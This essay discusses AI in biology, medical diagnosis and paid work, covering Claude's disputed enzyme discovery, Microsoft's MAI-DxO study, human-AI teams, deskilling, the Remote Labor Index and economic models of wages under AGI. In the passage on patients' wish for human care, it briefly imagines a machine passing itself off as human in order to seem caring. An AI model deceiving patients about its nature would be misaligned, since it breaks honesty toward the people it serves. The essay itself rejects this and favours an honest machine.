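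Some people think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years, when it could become much smarter. Amodei argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In the example above, he is right as long as the other eight years are fixed, because the thinking already takes almost no time and speeding it up would save little. If a far more capable system could shorten those eight years, perhaps by simulating the human body well enough to replace many experiments, the critic would be right. Amodei also expects AI to find ways around some of the limits eventually, so they disagree mostly about how soon.

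### What AI has done so far

The standard success story is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape in the laboratory could take years. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could, and two of its creators later shared a Nobel Prize. Amodei sees this as proof that AI can far outdo decades of careful modelling by people, at least on a narrow problem. But AlphaFold could learn from existing data, about 170,000 shapes that people had worked out by experiment over roughly half a century.

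AI systems now also design new proteins. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes asking Claude to design binders, small proteins that latch on to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Claude succeeded with 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with the field's typical 10–15%. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, a step that still takes weeks whatever the software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. If design used to take eight weeks and testing four, cutting design to two days would make design 28 times faster but the whole job only about 2.8 times faster.

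A binder needs much more work before it can become a medicine. Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, has already been tested in patients. The company used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule, which is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Results from a trial with 71 patients were published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 who took a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is encouraging, but the groups were small and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

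Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had succeeded in large late-stage trials by the end of 2025. Chemists designed it using physics simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on how much of the design AI has to do for a drug to qualify. Either way, patients in the trials had to take it for as long as they would have if chemists had designed it without AI.

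### The enzyme search and the Copenhagen team

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA, and databases may contain similar oddities that nobody has seen. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why people are likely to miss them in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The databases hold billions of protein sequences and double in size every four years. Ordinary programs can sort the sequences by features specified in advance, but they overlook anything else unusual. A human expert might notice it but can't look at every sequence.

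*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude searched 1.9 billion groups of related proteins in 21.5 hours without human input, using 949 separate agent sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

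The discovery came from a detour, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting this, the agent counted the copies and checked the pattern against published work. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. CRISPR uses short RNAs to guide its enzymes, so the new system might do something similar. But the scientists haven't yet shown that this enzyme is active or that it does anything with the RNAs, and in early October its function was still unknown.

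Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found essentially the same thing. The team had studied these enzymes for four years but had not published the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic understated how much people guided the search.

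There is some evidence that Claude noticed the pattern itself. Yoon and colleagues say the session records show it spotting the repeats in the DNA, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence comes from the company, but it makes simple recall less likely. It doesn't show how the scientists decided to search reverse transcriptases, and knowing where to look can be much of a discovery. They had an ordinary reason to choose these enzymes, since several important methods in biotechnology already depend on them.

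If Mestre is right, people had already made the discovery, so it wasn't beyond human ability. Claude would mainly have saved working hours, by examining more DNA in a day than a small team could read in years. The 21.5 hours and the four years may not be comparable, because the Copenhagen team may have spent much of that time trying to learn what the enzymes do, which Anthropic still has to find out.

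### More ideas than anyone can test

When it announced its research partnerships in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that biologists produce data faster than they can turn it into validated findings, partly because they still form hypotheses and interpret experiments by hand. AI is well suited to that work. In the enzyme search, it reduced 1.9 billion groups of proteins to 19 reports in less than a day. But each promising report adds to what people have to test. If AI speeds up only the early stages of research, untested hypotheses will accumulate, much like the unread proofs that worry Tao. That backlog may be harder to clear than one of proofs, which mathematicians can work through by reading, because testing a biological hypothesis can require a laboratory, several hundred mice and a year.

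AI can shorten the queue for laboratory testing by proposing better hypotheses, as long as it doesn't also propose far more of them. When 10–15% of protein designs work, a laboratory has to test roughly seven to ten for each success. At Claude's success rates, it has to test only three to five.

### Which human parts would last

People still wrote the brief for the enzyme search, read the reports and performed "all of the lab work", according to Anthropic, as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Machines could eventually take over most of this. Adaptyv Bio, one of the firms that tested Claude's proteins, describes a loop in which AI designs thousands of molecules, sends them to an automated laboratory and learns from the results. The firm sells laboratory testing, so it stands to gain from this future, but there is no obvious reason why a robot couldn't handle a pipette as well as a person.

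People also prepare data that AI systems would otherwise misread. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* warns that looking up a position in the wrong version of a genome can invalidate an analysis. The company found that agents were unreliable at searching a virus database until they had a tool built for it. With more tools like that, people will have less of this work to do.

Trial volunteers will probably remain necessary for much longer, because they contribute a human body. Good simulations might eventually replace many volunteers, but researchers can only learn whether a simulation is good by comparing its predictions with what happens in real people. Even after such testing, the first person to take a new kind of drug would run the risk that the simulation had missed something.

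Volunteers also have to consent to a trial, and a system can't do that for them, however capable it is. A trial on people who had not agreed to it would wrong them even if it produced the same data.

Understanding seems less secure as a human contribution here than in mathematics. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully knowing how they work, and hardly anyone refuses an operation for that reason. Patients would presumably also accept a cure that a machine found and no person understood, as long as trials had shown it was safe. Biologists may feel differently, since many chose the job to find things out, and Mestre's case shows how much being first can matter. But it would be hard to justify making patients wait longer for a cure so that a person could discover it.

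Somebody also has to choose which suffering to treat first. An AI could estimate how many years of life each programme would save. Those estimates wouldn't settle whether curing a disease that kills a few hundred children a year should come before relieving migraine in millions of adults, because people who accept the same numbers can still disagree about priorities. A wiser AI might produce better arguments, but the people who will live with the results deserve to be heard however well they argue.

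At present, companies often choose which diseases to work on. R&D World reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had begun its own drug programme for neglected diseases, though it hadn't said what it would do with promising candidates. That may well be a good choice, but a company made it. Such choices will probably get harder before they get easier, because if AI produces possible treatments faster than hospitals can test them, people will have to choose among more diseases for each place in a trial.

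## Diagnosing patients

Diagnosis involves much less waiting than drug development, and in several recent tests machines have done it better than doctors. If a machine is much better than the doctor, adding the doctor's opinion can make the diagnosis worse. Hospitals still put a doctor in charge of the machine, partly because two opinions seem safer than one.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, starts with very little information about a patient, as a doctor does, and has to decide what else to find out. Most medical AI receives all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A study of MAI-DxO appeared in *Science* on 22 October, accompanied by Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

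*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. It used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses them for being difficult and instructive. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding near a tonsil haven't improved with antibiotics. The doctor or machine can ask questions, order tests, or name a disease, which ends the case. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full record and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically. If a requested test isn't in the record, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test wasn't the right one to order. Another model then grades the diagnosis.

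MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, another picks tests to distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two monitor costs and check for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model working without the panel suspected that antibiotics were the cause, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

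In the published study, MAI-DxO got 83% of these very hard cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The first comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, who were generalists working alone and would normally send such patients to specialists. A team of specialists might do much better, but the study didn't test one. The machine may therefore mostly make up for nobody having time to learn all of medicine, which would help most where there are no specialists to ask. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and the machine still did much better than the physicians.

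The simulation also leaves out much of a doctor's work. The gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or lie about drinking. None of the hard cases in the earlier version involved a healthy person, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. As EconoTimes points out, a correct answer in a simulation doesn't show that a patient would have got better.

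Physicians helped design the panel, so its effect is a rough measure of what their expertise still adds to the models. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, Сизов (2026) says that the language model GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. The panel added about four points to that score and raised the newer GPT-5.5's from 72% to nearly 87%, but it made little difference on the emergency cases with either model.

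AI also outperforms physicians in tests on real patient records, though by a smaller margin. An OpenAI model that read emergency patients' records gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). The researchers said this didn't mean hospitals could remove physicians from diagnosis (Scientific Frontline, *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases*, 2026). Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with doctors'.

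### When a second opinion helps

Suppose a machine diagnoses 85 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor diagnoses 65. Both are right about 60 patients, only the machine is right about 25, only the doctor is right about 5, and neither is right about the other 10. If somebody always knew which of them to believe, the pair would get 90 right. The doctor can improve on the machine's results only for the 5 patients that the doctor alone diagnoses correctly, so a doctor who made all of the machine's mistakes could not improve on them at all.

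Usually the doctor has the last word. Suppose she overrules the machine in 12 of the 30 cases where exactly one of them is right, and she is right in two of those and wrong in ten. The pair then makes 85 + 2 − 10 = 77 correct diagnoses. This is much better than she would do alone, so she may well conclude that the machine is a useful assistant, although the machine alone would have correctly diagnosed eight more patients.

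Now suppose she overrules the machine only when she has information it lacks, such as a herbal remedy the patient left off the form. She does this five times and is right four times. Together they get 85 + 4 − 1 = 88 cases right, even though she is still a much worse diagnostician than the machine.

| Who decides | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 65 |
| Doctor who overrules the machine too often | 77 |
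| Machine alone | 85 |
| Doctor who overrules it only with special knowledge | 88 |
| Someone who always knows which of them is right | 90 |

Two judges together do better than the better one alone only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell, often enough, which one is wrong. Both conditions get harder to meet as the machine improves. If the machine diagnosed 97 patients correctly, there might be one patient about whom only the doctor was right and 33 about whom only the machine was. The doctor would have to pick out that one case from the 34, and wrongly overruling the machine even once would cancel the benefit.

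### How real teams perform

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium difference. But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small difference.

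The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

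Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 newer papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They again found that teams did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could support the second figure, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. Experiments without that test can show that AI helps doctors, but not whether doctors improve on the AI's results.

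Trials in medicine also leave open how well AI would do without doctors. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening included more than 105,000 women. In the AI group, software rated the risk in each scan, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Final results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed that cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). This is strong evidence that radiologists can screen well with the software's help, but the trial did not test the software without them.

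*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. Some clinicians had an AI tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. A tool like this can catch a mistake without the clinician having to decide when to ask for help. But again, no group relied on AI alone.

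In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians written cases and asked them what to do next for each patient. A random half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it, so the physicians did not detectably improve or worsen its answers.

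*Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) reports an interview with Alex Moehring, who ran an experiment with Nikhil Agarwal and others on giving radiologists AI predictions. The predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and treated them as independent of their own judgment even though both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have one assist the other.

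Vaccaro and colleagues' update is consistent with this, since teams that divided up the work tended to do better. Other differences between the experiments could explain that result. But it makes sense, because a doctor who examines the patient while a machine interprets the scan adds information, whereas one who rereads the scan may add only noise.

For now, doctors probably improve many real diagnoses because they can see and touch the patient, which the machine often can't. That advantage will shrink if machines get more information about the patient from cameras, sensors and complete records. Teams of humans and computers eventually lost their edge over computers alone in chess, but chess programs always had complete information about the board, which diagnostic systems often lack about the patient.

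### Losing the skill to check

Doctors must stay good at a task to catch a machine's mistakes, and relying on the machine may make that harder. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI can help by highlighting suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

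A drop of six percentage points is large, since every missed adenoma is a missed chance to prevent cancer. But the study was observational and had no comparison centres that went without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Such a change is plausible because even the examinations that used AI in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than doctors had found without it before. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done 2,000 examinations to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when the highlights weren't there, which would be easier to reverse.

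Beginners could be worse off, because they may never acquire the skill. In a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam, taken without the chatbot, than students who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. These results may not carry over to medical students, but they also learn by struggling with cases that a machine could now solve for them.

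People tend to go along with a machine even when they have lost no skill. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists scans with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%. Experience gave them some protection, which a doctor who has lost practice would lack.

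In the earlier example, the doctor with special knowledge rescued four patients and harmed one. If, with less practice, she rescued only two and harmed three, the pair would get 84 right instead of 88, which is worse than the machine alone. She would still sign off every diagnosis, so the safeguard would look as strong as before to an outsider. She would also be unable to take over properly if the machine broke down.

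Losing a skill isn't always bad. Doctors once diagnosed diabetes by tasting urine, and they no longer need that skill. Hospitals could let some other diagnostic skills lapse if a machine is reliable enough and a second machine that makes different mistakes can check it. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that AI models from different families may make similar mistakes. Until hospitals have good evidence that the two machines' mistakes differ, they have reason to keep doctors in practice. They could have doctors record an opinion before seeing the machine's, or do some examinations unaided. Once the machine is clearly better, though, each unaided examination gives that patient a worse chance of a correct diagnosis so that the doctor can stay useful to others.

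### What accuracy does not measure

A correct diagnosis often leaves the hardest decision open. Two men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer can reasonably choose differently. One might have surgery because he can't bear to wait and see, while the other avoids it because he fears incontinence more than the cancer. Someone has to learn what each man cares about in order to advise him.

A machine could be good at diagnosing patients because it has time to listen and people may tell it more. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), people answered personal questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person did. Doctors still seem to be better at turning a diagnosis into a workable plan. When Google tried its conversational system AMIE with urgent-care patients before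 their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases, but doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective, according to ReachMD. Machines could close that gap by learning more about local clinics and prices, but patients would still have to supply their own preferences, however well a machine predicted them.

Nadine Montgomery, a British woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk, because she thought the chance of serious harm was very small and that women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left severely disabled. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. The doctor's estimate of the danger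 may have been accurate, but the decision belonged to Montgomery. A machine with even better estimates should still explain the risk to her. It could probably do so more clearly than many doctors, but it couldn't consent for her.

Accountability is harder to transfer to a machine. If a doctor makes a terrible mistake, the patient can demand an explanation and a regulator can stop the doctor from practising. A company could pay compensation for its machine's mistakes and withdraw a faulty product, which might protect patients just as well. But some patients also want a person to face them and admit fault, and it is unclear whether a machine could do that. Having a doctor sign off on the machine's diagnoses wouldn't solve the problem if the doctor couldn't realistically catch its errors. The doctor would just take the blame, when it would be fairer to hold responsible whoever chose the system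 and decided how to use it.

Many patients also say they want a human doctor. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,472 people in the United States to choose between a human specialist and an AI clinic, and 53% chose the human. More chose AI when their own doctor told them it was more accurate. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when a person would do the assessment, compared with 26% when a computer would. They attributed the reluctance largely to a belief that a machine would overlook what was unique about each patient.

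Much of this preference is therefore about getting good treatment. A patient who avoids the machine because it might miss something will presumably change their mind once it clearly misses less. But some of the preference seems to be for human attention itself. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, gave people sympathetic replies to their personal experiences. AI had written all the replies, but people felt more understood when they believed a person had written them. Some also chose to wait much longer for a human reply instead of getting one from AI at once. The participants were not patients, but someone who has just learned they have cancer may care even more about whether anyone is concerned for them.

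A machine that passed as human could give patients the feeling, but only by deceiving them. An honest machine can offer patience and kind words, which many people value. The patients who used AMIE were highly satisfied, but they also saw a doctor afterwards, so they didn't have to choose between the two. For many patients who can't get an appointment, a good machine would be better than nobody.

A patient who wants someone to care about them doesn't necessarily need that person to make the diagnosis. A nurse, a friend or a doctor who no longer interprets scans could sit with the patient while a machine works out what is wrong. If the machine saves a doctor half an hour, the hospital can let the doctor spend that time with the patient or use it for two more appointments.

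## Paid work when machines can do every task

A doctor who leaves diagnosis to a machine still has patients to examine and advise, but a freelancer who sells logos or floor plans can lose the whole fee to a machine that produces the finished product. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI used this kind of freelance work to measure how much paid work AI can do by itself.

### Freelance projects and whole jobs

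To build the test in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork and added a few projects from elsewhere. Each of the 240 projects includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and what the professional delivered. Half of the projects had taken more than 11.5 hours, and some had taken over 100. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

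The AI receives the brief and the files and has to deliver the work without asking questions. Three people then compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index is the percentage of projects on which the majority judges the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Some agents handed in eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and about 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the improvement came from a better set-up, which gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3%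 for the new model and 17.9% for the version before it.

The 41% figure could mean that AI can do about two-fifths of every freelancer's projects, or all the projects of some freelancers and none of the others', so it doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of jobs. The second reading is probably closer to the truth, because AI's successes cluster in certain kinds of work. The early ones were mostly in audio, images, report writing and simple data graphics. The Center for AI Safety found that longer projects are no harder for AI. It may take minutes to do coding that would take a person hours, but it still fails at transcribing music.

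The index also leaves out much of what people do at work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded open-ended roles and projects that involve dealing with clients, working in a team or being somewhere in person. An AI that scored 100% might still be a poor tutor or project manager. But they also excluded most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, which lowers the score.

Even in these projects, people wrote a brief complete enough to work from and had to judge the result. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.25%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch.

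Tests on real employees' work give similar results. The research organisation Epoch AI marked AI systems on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A month later, Hong tried six models, including the newest, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

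By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its managers were looking more for judgement and less for technical knowledge. Judgement is valuable there because the agents need supervision, and that need will shrink if they become more reliable.

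### Which part of the job the machine takes

When a machine takes over only part of a job, pay can rise or fall depending on which tasks it takes. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two kinds of American clerk whose work computers partly automated. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept difficult ones such as working out why two sets of accounts disagreed. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and employment fell by 32% while wages rose by 39%. Inventory clerks lost the harder tasks of tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and shelf-stacking. More people could do the job, so employment rose by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

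Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise each occupation required by how specialised the vocabulary in its task descriptions was. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18%. This suggests that an expert's pay depends on how few other people can do the work as well as on how useful the work is. A diagnostic machine that let nurses do some of doctors' work could therefore lower doctors' pay, even if it helped doctors cure more patients.

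New kinds of expertise also appear. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. They point out that the people who lose from automation are rarely the ones who get the new jobs. Past machines could do only certain tasks, so people could move to the others. The accounting clerks did well only because there was still work the computer couldn't do. A machine that learns new work as quickly as people do could take the new jobs as soon as they appear.

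### Comparative advantage

Even if machines are better than people at every task, people may still be able to sell their work because of comparative advantage, the principle that a producer worse at everything can still gain by doing what it is least bad at. The economist David Ricardo used this principle in 1817 to explain why countries trade. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes the rise in the Remote Labor Index as AI's growing capabilities set against people's comparative advantage.

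Suppose that Ana and an AI can both translate documents and draw floor plans:

| | Translations per hour | Floor plans per hour | Translations given up for each plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The AI translates 50 times as fast as Ana and draws plans 20 times as fast. But in the time it takes to draw one plan, the AI could make five translations, while Ana could make only two in the time she takes, so she has a comparative advantage in drawing plans.

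If Ana works alone for ten hours and divides her time equally, she makes five plans and ten translations. If she draws plans all day instead, she makes ten. She can keep five and trade the other five to the AI's owner for three translations each, which leaves her with five plans and 15 translations. The owner also gains, because the AI would have needed 15 minutes to draw those five plans, and in that time it can make 25 translations, ten more than the owner gave Ana.

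The owner buys from Ana because the AI can do something more valuable with those 15 minutes. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* describes a hopeful version of this argument, in which people are like ants beside a superintelligence, but it might still find a use for them because doing one task means not doing another.

### What happens when copies are cheap

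This bargain depends on there being only one AI. If anybody could run another copy for $2 an hour, competition would push the price of a translation down to two cents and the price of a plan to ten cents. Ana draws one plan an hour, so she would earn ten cents an hour. She would still have a comparative advantage in plans, since translating would earn her only four cents an hour, but a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that she can live on what she earns.

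In general, a person's hourly wage can't stay above

(hours of computing that replace one hour of the person's work) × (price of an hour of computing)

For Ana this is three minutes of computing at $2 an hour. Some freelancers' pay may already be close to such a limit. The average project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 28.9 hours and cost about $633, or roughly $22 an hour. The Center for AI Safety capped Claude Fable 5 at $150 a project. A freelancer who matched that price on a project of average length would earn about $5 an hour. The limit on pay applies only to work the AI does acceptably, and a client might pay more for someone who answers questions and takes responsibility.

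Ana's wage would have fallen to ten cents an hour, but prices would have fallen too. Her ten cents buys five translations, more than the two she could have made herself in an hour. If machines made everything she needed that cheaply, she would be better off than before.

The danger comes from things machines can't make more of, especially land. Suppose the field that grows Ana's food could earn its owner $5 a day with solar panels that power computers. Ana, or the farmer who feeds her, would have to pay at least $5 a day to keep the field in crops, but Ana earns only $1 for ten hours of work. The most anyone would pay for her work would be less than she needs to live.

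Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. They could pull a plough as well as ever, but once tractors were cheap, their work no longer paid for their feed. Unlike horses, people can own land and machines, which could give them an income even if their work no longer paid enough to live on.

### Restrepo's model

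The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to a whole economy in the long run. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

L + Q/α

where L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the computing power, and α is how much computing it takes to replace one unit of labour. Work that a computer could never do would have an infinite α. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for everything, including physical work, where he counts the energy for the machines as part of the computing.

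Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without ever more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests that it might include hospitality, crafts, judging court cases and academic economics.

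In the model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. Leaving some of it entirely to people, as Ricardo's principle might seem to suggest, would hold everything else back. If machines built the houses and only people wired them, the number of finished houses would depend on the number of electricians. As computing became more plentiful, it would make sense to use some of it for wiring. People could still work as electricians, but they would no longer limit how many houses got built.

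Once this has happened, labour simply adds to computing. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now all the computing power in the economy, H is the computing it would take to replace everybody's labour, and A is how much output a unit of computing produces. Each worker earns A times the computing that would replace them.

With A = 1, H = 100 and Q = 100, output is 200, and workers receive 100, or half. If computing grows to 10,000, output rises to 10,100 and workers still receive 100, now about 1%. Nobody's pay has fallen, but nearly all the growth has gone to the owners of computers. As computing keeps growing, labour's share of income approaches zero.

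The limit on wages also applies to people in supplementary work. If they earned more than the cost of the computing that could replace them, employers would replace them. They may keep their jobs only because so many people want the work that the pay is too low for automation to be worthwhile. Restrepo's title refers to how little difference human work would make. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

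He also finds, reassuringly, that workers' total pay never falls below what it was before AGI. If 1% of workers were sent to a zone where they produced things in the old way, they would produce as much there as they used to. In an efficient economy, moving them can't raise total output, so they must have been adding, and therefore earning, at least that much outside the zone.

This guarantee covers workers only as a group, so some can still lose heavily. It also assumes that only labour and computing are scarce, but workers in the old-fashioned zone would need land, and would have to outbid the computer owners for it. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he thinks AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Most importantly, his proof starts from an economy with no computing at all. People today already earn more because they work with powerful machines that can't yet replace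 them, and the proof doesn't show that they would keep that extra pay.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model work as many small tasks that differ in complexity, and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and automation is slow enough, wages can keep rising forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, which takes 20 years in one scenario and five in another. Wages can also fall earlier if machines take over tasks so quickly that too many workers crowd into the remaining ones.

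In both models, labour ends up as a mere substitute for machines. They seem to differ on wages mostly because they start from different economic conditions. Korinek and Suh start from an economy where workers are scarce and have plenty of equipment, so wages are high at first and can fall far.

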